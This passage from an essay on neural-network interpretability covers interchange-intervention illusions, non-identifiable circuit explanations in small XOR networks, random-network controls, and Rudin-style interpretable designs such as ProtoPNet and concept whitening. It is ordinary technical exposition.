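| Dog, with Q from the cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, with the average of P and Q from the cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The average of P and Q is 0.5 for the cat and 0 for the dog. To give the dog picture the cat's average without changing the difference between P and Q, the researcher has to set both to 0.5. The cat score then rises to 1, as it does for a real cat. The researcher might conclude that the network recognises cats by this average, but it uses R, which the intervention didn't change. The score rises because the intervention turns a difference in P, which has no effect on the output, into a change in Q, which affects the output but never differs between the pictures.

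Researchers often search for the mixture that gives the best result when they swap it, so they may find mixtures like this by accident. Wu, Geiger, Huang and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would count some sensible explanations as illusions. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated its interventions.

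Both sides could be partly right. The example shows that a successful swap isn't proof, even if the general definition also rules out some good explanations. A researcher can look for the problem by swapping the parts of a mixture separately and by checking whether the changed state resembles any state that real inputs produce. In the example, no real picture gives Q an activation of 0.5.

Swapping one unit at a time avoids this particular trap, as the rows for P and Q show, but forcing a unit to an activation the researcher chooses does not. If someone set Q to 1, the cat score would rise to 2, although Q never contributes to the score of a real cat. When OpenAI forced CLIP's finance unit to fire, the model classified a dog as a piggy bank. This showed how later layers treat a high activation, but showing that real piggy banks get their scores in the same way would take further evidence.

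Ablation can create unnatural states. If a unit's activation is normally between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes information but also gives later layers a value they don't normally receive. A drop in accuracy may only show that those layers can't handle the zero. Fixing the unit at its average of 5 disturbs the network less, but it can still produce combinations with other units that never occur in practice.

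### The same unit in other networks

Olah has suggested a different source of evidence, which he calls universality. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that the same features form in networks with different designs and training data, and finds it even more remarkable that the same circuits form. He compares this to the similar anatomies of different animals. His team had found curve detectors in every vision model they had examined in detail. Shah, who admires the work, described universality in 2021 as the most speculative of the work's main claims, with anecdotes in its favour but no direct support.

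If the claim is right, it answers part of Rudin's objection. A unit that keeps appearing in separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident, and no observer put it there. But its label can still be wrong. If ten networks learn from photographs in which boats always float on water, all ten may contain a unit that could be detecting either boats or water. Finding the unit in all ten would make it more interesting but wouldn't show which of the two it detects. It would be more useful to study a network trained on pictures of boatyards, where boats and water appear separately.

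The statistician Bin Yu has a stricter way to use agreement. Yu's slides for a talk, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (2019), describe a study of 71 living neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex that is hard to characterise. For each neuron, the researchers fed the pictures from the experiment to an image classifier and fitted a regression that predicted the neuron's activity from the classifier's activations. They used three classifiers, including GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), three layers from each, and two kinds of regression, which gave 18 models that all predicted well.

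The researchers then produced a synthetic image to maximise each model's prediction. Any one image might reflect a quirk of one model, so Yu trusts only what is stable across all of them. Yu presents this rule as a defence against "model-hacking", which means choosing whichever model gives the desired result. For one neuron, the images kept showing curves, even when the researchers used compressed versions of a network. They also produced consensus images, for which the models had to agree.

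Someone who hoped to find a face neuron would have to find faces in all 18 images. This requirement addresses the claim that the observer selects the explanation. Rudin argues that because many different models can predict the same data equally well, we should choose an interpretable one. Yu starts from the same fact but keeps only the conclusions that the models share.

Yu calls stability a minimum requirement, but it isn't enough, because all three classifiers are convolutional networks and can share a mistake. In her example, she judged that the even spacing of the curves in the images was probably an artefact of the size of the networks' filters, not a sign that the neuron prefers a repeating pattern. The models' predictions for cropped images suggested that small segments of curve mattered. Experimenters can settle the matter by showing the images to an animal and recording from the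 neuron. Yu notes that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had already published an experiment of this kind.

Her rule needs some adjustment for artificial units. The 18 models are rival accounts of one neuron, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. But a unit that exists in only one of two classifiers can still have a correct label, because the classifiers aren't rival accounts of the same thing. A closer equivalent would be to label one unit with many methods and probing datasets, and keep only what the labels share. If the labels include "crosswalk", "fence" and "horizontal lines", what they share may be the lines.

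Some tests in 2026 address Paulo and Belrose's narrower question of whether sparse autoencoders with different random seeds find the same components. The answer depends partly on how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both a loose and a strict standard. Under the loose standard, a component counts as paired if any component in the other run has a similarity to it above 0.7, even if several components share that partner. The strict standard, which Paulo and Belrose used, requires one-to-one pairs. The paper also ignores the sign when comparing directions, so two components that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

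Two components can have similar directions but different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares the effects of ablating matched components. It recommends reporting both how many pairs have similar directions and how many pass a test on the network's output. In the vision network DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is not yet known whether the share keeps rising closer to the output.

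This is a better test than similarity alone because it combines recurrence with intervention. It is still much weaker than what Olah claimed, because every autoencoder in such a comparison is trained on the same network. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate the probability that a component similar to a given one will reappear in another run, and a researcher could publish that probability next to the component's label. If it were high, another run would probably find the component again, but the reader still would not know whether "boat" or "water" is the right name for it.

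## When several interpretations pass every test

Better tests rule out some rival interpretations, but they may leave more than one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, repeat an example from Wu and colleagues. Two research teams explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but their proposed mechanisms were incompatible. If no accepted test can decide between two such explanations, perhaps the observer does choose between them after all.

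### When do two explanations conflict?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data could, in principle, determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Explanations are identifiable if only one of them meets a fixed set of standards for validity.

Different explanations don't always conflict. A car stopped because the driver pressed the brake, and also because friction turned its motion into heat. These accounts describe one event at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on which algorithm the network runs or which units carry out the steps.

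Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some begin with a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then work out what its units compute. They judge the circuit by its error:

circuit error = inputs on which the circuit and the whole network disagree ÷ all inputs

Others begin with a candidate algorithm and look for units whose activations correspond to its intermediate steps. They test the match with interchange interventions, which swap in activations from a run on another input. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

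IIA = pairs of inputs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap ÷ all pairs of inputs

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain unit represents the first condition, which is false for the inputs 0 and 0 and true for 0 and 1. If we change this condition to true while the algorithm is running on 0 and 0, the algorithm outputs 1. The network passes this trial if it also outputs 1 when we copy the unit's activation from a run on 0 and 1 into a run on 0 and 0. There are four combinations of input values, which make 16 ordered pairs of combinations, and the IIA is 1 if the network passes the trials for all 16 pairs.

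### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, which nobody could do for InceptionV1.

A search found 85 circuits with an error of zero. Each circuit's units were then tested to see whether they could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR. This test went through the layers in order, chose a threshold for each unit, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a gate that would produce these values from the previous units' values. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. A second test started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to match them to the network's activations. It found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of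 1, including some for each algorithm.

A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. The table shows part of two of these interpretations, with units A and B in the first hidden layer and C and D in the second.

| Inputs | A | B | C | D, lower threshold | D, higher threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
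| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit the circuit's activations for every input it can receive. In the first, C is 1 when the inputs are equal, and the output is the opposite of C. D has the lower threshold and does not affect the output. In the second, D has the higher threshold and computes XOR, so the output copies D, and C does not affect the output.

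But the two interpretations imply different results for an intervention. Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on two equal inputs and gives C the activation it has for unequal ones, without changing D. The output should change if it is the opposite of C, and stay the same if it is a copy of D. The result might also fit neither interpretation well, because the output unit adds weighted activations from both C and D. The search for consistent gates involved no interventions, so the 114,230 interpretations probably include many that such an experiment would rule out.

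Some of the other differences matter even less. With the lower threshold, D could be the gate "A or B" or a copy of A. These gates differ only when A is 0 and B is 1. Since A means "not both" and B means "neither", no input can produce that combination.

IIA is a stricter standard because it requires the network to respond correctly to interventions. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 12 ways. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which intermediate values count as true. For example, "at least one and not both" becomes "not (both or neither)" if we reverse the meaning of each intermediate value. Counting each pair once leaves two algorithms and six ways to place them in the network. One algorithm computes "at least one and not both", and the other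 computes this and then checks again that at least one input is 1. Either algorithm can use either of two first-layer units for "at least one".

The very large counts come mostly from a weak standard, but a stricter one still leaves more than one explanation. In one set of experiments, networks of the same size averaged 107,000 interpretations of circuits but only 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 placements. The smaller counts are more troubling because those explanations passed the stricter test.

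### Do larger networks have fewer explanations?

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of placements, or places in the network where an algorithm might be, rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

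Training networks to compute several logical functions at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per function fell as functions were added, up to four, and then showed no further significant change. The fall fits the researchers' expectation that a network with more to compute would use its units more efficiently.

Networks trained to a very low error aligned with slightly fewer algorithms, but each algorithm still had as many placements. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but increased the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function also had several explanations, so training can't be the only cause.

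They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by a narrow section with three units per layer. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in the narrow section alone. Any valid circuit in the wide section could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

This is weak evidence about a network like InceptionV1. The narrow section is about as small as the XOR networks, and the researchers designed it to be searchable. The counts are also large partly because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. XOR has only four possible inputs, while an explanation of a vision network has to fit an enormous number of photographs, which should rule out many more rival explanations.

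In the experiments, the number of explanations rose with the number of units and fell with the number of tasks. Image classifiers have far more units and tasks, so these results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not affect large models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why the problem would disappear.

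### When any mapping will do

The XOR experiments matched each step of an algorithm to particular units. Many researchers allow more flexible matches, because a network may spread one variable over a whole layer. They often rely on a theory called causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if, under some mapping between their states, interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on the mechanisms inside networks, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works.

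The definition doesn't require the mapping to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes it too easy to satisfy. They assume the following:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations will produce any given output.
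- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, if we consider only interventions that use values from real inputs.

Each input leaves its own distinct state in a layer, so an unrestricted mapping can work like a codebook that pairs each state with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When a researcher swaps one of the values, the codebook can translate the new combination into a state that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

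The theorem guarantees that such a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to choose a name.

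Flexible, nonlinear mappings reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights, even though such models can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that had never learned it. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to complete the sentences correctly only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

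Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the layer's activations before the swap, gave more sensible results. Their scores roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This seems like a reason to trust linear mappings, and Sutter and colleagues find it appealing, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Some networks also seem to encode information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how a network stores information before they can use the method to find out what the network computes.

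Sutter and colleagues also found, perhaps more usefully, that the flexible mapping's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. The mapping had apparently learned a lot about particular names but little about how the model handles names in general. They conclude that success on new inputs should be a crucial part of judging such mappings.

### Rocks, walls and computers

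Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a fixed number of states. Suppose a machine passes through the states P, Q and P. A rock changes slightly from minute to minute, so we can call its physical states during the first and third minutes "P" and its states during the second "Q". The rock has then passed through the same sequence as the machine. John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure. He concluded that people assign computations to physical things rather than discover them there, which sounds much like the most radical form of Rudin's objection.

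David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that these mappings are too permissive. A computer running WordStar would also have responded correctly if the user had pressed a different key, but Putnam's mapping doesn't guarantee that the rock would. Chalmers also argued that if a computation's state has several parts, each part must correspond to a separate part of the object. An ordinary rock is very unlikely to meet both conditions for a complicated program.

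IIA already includes something like the condition about different keys, because it tests what happens when a variable takes a value from another input. Sutter and colleagues show that this test isn't enough if the mapping can mix all of a layer's units together before assigning variables to parts of the result. Requiring each variable to have its own part of the network itself, as Chalmers did for physical objects, would exclude many of these mappings. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim, because it applies only to networks that perform the task and preserve information about their inputs, and only to algorithms that give the right answers.

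Chalmers meant his conditions to rule out the claim that every object implements every computation. They still allow a single system to implement many computations, as he accepted. For example, some of the XOR networks aligned with more than one algorithm even when each step had its own unit.

### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they use standards such as accuracy and consistency to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these standards and call them explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important for choosing between explanations of a network: simplicity, success with data that weren't available when the explanation was proposed, and being hard to vary.

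An explanation is easy to vary if its defenders can adjust it to fit whatever happens. The label "cat faces and car fronts" is like this, because people can add flames and foxes to the list as they turn up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Adding an item to a unit's label makes the label more complex, so the addition is an improvement only if it increases accuracy enough to outweigh the added complexity.

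Simplicity would favour the XOR algorithm that checks "at least one" once over the algorithm that checks it twice. But different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, the autoencoder with nine components, such as "blue square", is simpler if we count the components active for each picture. The autoencoder with six components, such as "blue" and "square", is simpler if we measure the length of a full description, because its list of components is shorter and both autoencoders take log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits to specify a picture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length here, but say that finding a suitable measure of simplicity for interpretability in general is still an open problem.

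Simplicity may also be a poor guide to trained networks, because training rewards correct outputs and doesn't usually reward a short algorithm. A network might really check "at least one" twice, in which case a simpler explanation with only one check would be wrong. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

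*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only the left unit reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only the right unit. The two circuits are equally simple and are exact mirror images, so there is no way to choose between them without treating the two units differently.

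An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If we set the left unit to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only the right unit predicts 0, because it leaves out the left unit. The circuit with only the left unit fails the corresponding test on the right unit, and only the circuit with both units passes both tests. The two smaller circuits seemed like rivals because the network has a spare pathway. The best explanation includes both, so the choice between them is not subjective. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which interventions would reveal the spare pathways.

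### Comparison with random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

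The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which can go wrong in four ways.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the sample or the random seed | Repeated runs, and corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Allowing other kinds of explanation |
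| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | More informative interventions, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is not evidence for what the researcher claims | Comparison with suitable random networks |

The salmon was a case of estimation error. A common mismatch is to train a probe that can read a property from a layer's activations, and then claim that the network computes that property. The property may already have been in the input.

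To check for this, researchers can run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This value measures how surprising that score would be if training had made no difference.

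*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. In the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance in every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The usual comparison with guessing made the results look much stronger because much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing.

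Some results do pass the test. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the last layers of a trained Pythia model than on copies that kept its representations of individual words but had random weights in the layers. Training the layers had therefore added to the information about location already in the word representations.

Random controls would expose the perfect alignments that Sutter's team found in untrained language models, just as they exposed well-labelled sparse autoencoder components in random transformers. But they can't decide between two explanations that both do better on the trained network than on random ones. The paper acknowledges this and calls such controls a low bar. The result also depends on which random network a researcher uses, because randomising every weight tests something different from randomising one layer.

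### Do we need a single explanation?

People may want different things from an explanation. In the network with two pathways, an engineer who wants to shrink it only needs to know that either unit is enough, while one who wants to predict what happens when a unit breaks needs an account that includes both. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But once a researcher has decided which questions to answer, what kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors, how well each explanation does is objective.

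This view, called explanatory pluralism, deals well with accounts at different levels of detail. It doesn't help with the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and kind of explanation in advance and still found conflicts. Researchers could also choose questions that favour the explanation they like. To address this, the paper recommends that they report their choices so that readers can recognise them as assumptions.

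By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and that there is one ideal explanation of those steps for it to match. They also say that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and what they want to do. These claims are compatible because two explanations can both be accurate while leaving out different details. But matching the steps may not remove every conflict. The two interpretations of units C and D fit the same activations but differ on where a threshold lies and which unit matters.

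Pragmatists may not mind several explanations, as long as each lets them predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues took this view in the dispute over interchange interventions that activate normally unused parts of a network. One of their arguments was that their method remains useful even if it doesn't describe the model's usual mechanism, because it still predicts and changes the model's behaviour.

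It is hard to say which predictions count. The flexible mappings in the experiment with names were perfect on familiar names and poor on new ones, so a pragmatist who tested only familiar names would have accepted them. Two explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may give different ones for the next input, and people who want to know whether a network is safe usually care about inputs that nobody has tried. A useful result may also have little to do with what the network has learned. For example, someone could sort film reviews using a probe on a copy of BERT with random weights.

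A stricter pragmatist could require an explanation to succeed on new inputs and new interventions. This would eliminate many false explanations, but it would also make the pragmatist's standard much like that of a researcher who wants the true explanation. The two would then differ only over explanations that no possible experiment could distinguish.

### What the results mean for Rudin's objection

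Rudin's objection could mean that there is no correct interpretation, that the evidence doesn't show which one is correct, or that nobody should rely on one in an important decision. The XOR results mainly support the second claim, but they also change it, because the researchers didn't lack data about the network. They knew every weight and could run every possible input, but their standards for judging explanations were too weak to narrow the candidates to one. The third premise in the reconstruction of Rudin's argument is that the usual standards have this weakness.

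The argument that there is no correct interpretation is weaker. The rival accounts of C and D predict different results from an intervention, and the small circuits in the two-pathway network both leave out something real. If two interpretations differ only in reversing the meaning of every 0 and 1, there is nothing to discover about which is correct, but hardly anyone would call that a disagreement about how the network works. The alignments with random language models would support the argument only if all mappings were equally good, but a mapping that fails on new names is worse than one that works on them.

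A circuit's perfect score is weaker evidence that it is the right explanation if dozens of other circuits would have scored the same. Anyone certifying a medical network based on one circuit should find out whether the researchers looked for others, and whether the alternatives would behave differently when part of the network fails or the hospital changes its equipment.

None of these experiments tested labels like "dog head", which are claims about what activates a single unit. A researcher can check such a label on new pictures without knowing the whole algorithm. The results matter more for claims about how units work together. The hand-written curve detectors, for example, are good evidence that one account of the circuit works, but they don't rule out others that would work as well. Méloux and colleagues list the phrase "the curve circuit" among examples from published papers that suggest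 researchers assume there is only one.

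## Whether networks built to be interpretable avoid the objection

Rudin proposes training networks that people can follow, so that nobody has to explain them afterwards. In its strongest form, the argument is that if the explanation is the computation itself, there is no competing explanation to choose. This is true of the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, because the computer applies the same rules that people read. Rudin's laboratory has tried to give image classifiers a similar property with two designs, ProtoPNet and concept whitening.

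### Identifying birds by comparison

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Their main test used 200 species of bird. The network works in four steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list of numbers at each position.
2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers from one position in a training photograph of that species.
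3. For each prototype, the network finds the position in the new photograph whose list is closest and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. If both weights are 1, these two comparisons add 10.9 points to the total for that species.

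Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each picture has a part close to a prototype of its own species, and no part close to a prototype of another. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of its species. The third adjusts the weights in the last layer and pushes the ones that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a finch".

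The table gives the accuracy on cropped photographs of birds, where each ProtoPNet uses the convolutional layers of the ordinary network in its row.

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

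Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but the combined network can have 6,000 prototypes. ProtoPNets fell further behind on uncropped photographs, where single networks reached 73% to 76% and a combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best competitor in the paper's comparison reached 86.5%.

Chen, Li and colleagues stress that their network's explanations are "actually used during classification". This is a good answer to Rudin's complaint about surrogates. The explanation lists the scores and weights that the network uses in the last step of its computation, so it can't misdescribe that step.

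### Naming the axes in advance

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, assigns meanings to some of a layer's units during training. The paper calls the units axes, because each activation gives a picture's position along one dimension of a space. The method replaces a standard part of one layer and works as follows:

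1. Somebody chooses concepts, such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", and collects pictures of each.
2. The new part shifts and rescales the layer's activations so that every axis has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two axes correlate. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. It rotates the axes so that airplanes activate one of them as strongly as possible, beds another, and so on. The rotation leaves the axes uncorrelated.
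4. Training alternates between improving the classification and improving the rotation.

In symbols, the new activations are

z = QᵀW(x − μ)

where x is the original list of activations, μ is its average, W does the whitening and Q does the rotation.

Whitening matters because different concepts can otherwise point in nearly the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average similarity between pictures of different concepts was about 0.74 in an ordinary network. It stayed at about 0.74 when the researchers trained the units to recognise the concepts without whitening, and fell to 0.05 with concept whitening.

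The method barely changed accuracy on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. After one extra pass through the training data, accuracy went from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG-16, from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18, from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50 and from 55.3% to 55.5% for DenseNet-161. But each network had only three named concepts, so 509 of the 512 axes in a late layer of ResNet-18 had no assigned meaning. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that the method helps show what a network does but does not provide a full understanding of its computations.

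### Many models of one dataset

Rudin has a general reason to expect that interpretable models can be accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind that fit the training data almost as well as the best one:

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + θ

Here θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

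*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) restates the argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model within δ of it, it also contains that simple model. If it contains several such regions that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the world, which leaves many models about equally good. Measuring the set directly is hard, so Rudin and colleagues suggest running several different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

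This argument depends mostly on the assumption that there is always a simple model with similar accuracy. That is plausible for the decision trees and polynomials that Semenova and colleagues studied on 52 datasets. For photographs, it isn't obvious which models should count as simple, and a network with 2,000 prototypes is hardly simple in the way a short decision tree is. Rudin and colleagues instead cite examples of networks, such as ProtoPNet and those with concept whitening, that have matched unconstrained ones. Whether these networks belong to the Rashomon set depends on θ. Judging roughly by accuracy on new pictures, a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-34 belongs if we accept a drop of four percentage points, but not if we accept only two.

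Having many models of one dataset differs from having many explanations of one model. The rival explanations of an XOR network concerned a single set of weights. The models in a Rashomon set have different weights and may reason differently, so true accounts of two of them need not conflict. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), from Rudin's group, removed prototype 414 from a ProtoPNet and got another model with similar performance that gave prototype 415 about twice as much weight. Each model's scores and weights correctly describe that model.

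Choosing an interpretable model from a set of equally accurate ones avoids a dispute about how to explain the model, but it limits what the explanation can tell us about the world. If one skin-cancer model relies on a lesion's border and an equally accurate one relies on its colour, the explanation a patient receives depends on the hospital's choice of model as well as on her skin.

### Does "this" look like "that"?

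According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is easy to analyse, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties, but not that a person would find two patches similar whenever the network scores them as similar.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this in two ways. In the first, they took photographs in which ProtoPNet matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a bird's head to a stored head. They changed some pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, to make the network match the prototype somewhere else, such as the bird's stomach. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly before and after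 the change.

For each picture, the researchers tried to move any of the five most similar prototypes. They moved at least one for 99.5% of 200 pictures on a network based on ResNet-18, and for 93.0% on one based on ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately altered pictures reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

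A defender of ProtoPNet can reply that nobody makes such changes to ordinary photographs, and that similar changes can make almost any image classifier give wrong answers. The other experiment is harder to dismiss because it used a change that might happen by accident if the pictures came from different sources. The researchers compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, then tested the networks on pictures with the same compression and on the originals.

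| Convolutional layers | Accuracy with the same compression | Accuracy on the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks evidently relied on compression traces that people barely notice. In the training pictures, the heads of some species always came with these traces, just as boats always came with water in the invented dataset. Someone who saw a head of such a species next to a stored one would reasonably think that the head itself had been decisive. The similarity score accurately reflected the computation, but it didn't show what the patches had in common.

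Compressing a random half of the training pictures largely solved this problem. The networks then scored between 74.6% and 77.7% on both kinds of picture, and their similarity scores became steadier, though not completely steady. But this solution helps only if someone already suspects compression is the problem.

The picture of a prototype is also only an indirect view of what the network compares, which is lists of numbers. To display a prototype, Chen, Li and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5% of its activation map, and a different cut-off would give a different rectangle. A viewer who sees a red head in the rectangle still has to work out whether the colour, the shape or something else produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for explaining the prototypes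 after training, which is a post-hoc interpretation, although the network was designed not to need one.

### Units that carry more than their names

Another design is the concept bottleneck model, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes as two parts in sequence. The first predicts from the picture whether each named concept is present, and the second predicts the category from those concept predictions. For a bird, the concepts might include "red head" and "long bill". A user who sees that a concept prediction is wrong can correct that prediction by hand.

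A concept prediction can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has one concept, "red head", and must distinguish two equally common species that both have red heads. A classifier given only the true value of the concept could not exceed 50% accuracy. But the model may learn to output 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. Both numbers correctly indicate a red head, but the difference between them identifies the species, so the model classifies every bird correctly.

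*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. In this example, the excess is 50 percentage points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task using mutual information. Here the predicted concept carries one bit of information about the species, while the true concept carries none. Correcting a concept can then cause an error. If a user changes the 0.7 to its true value of 1, the model switches to the wrong species.

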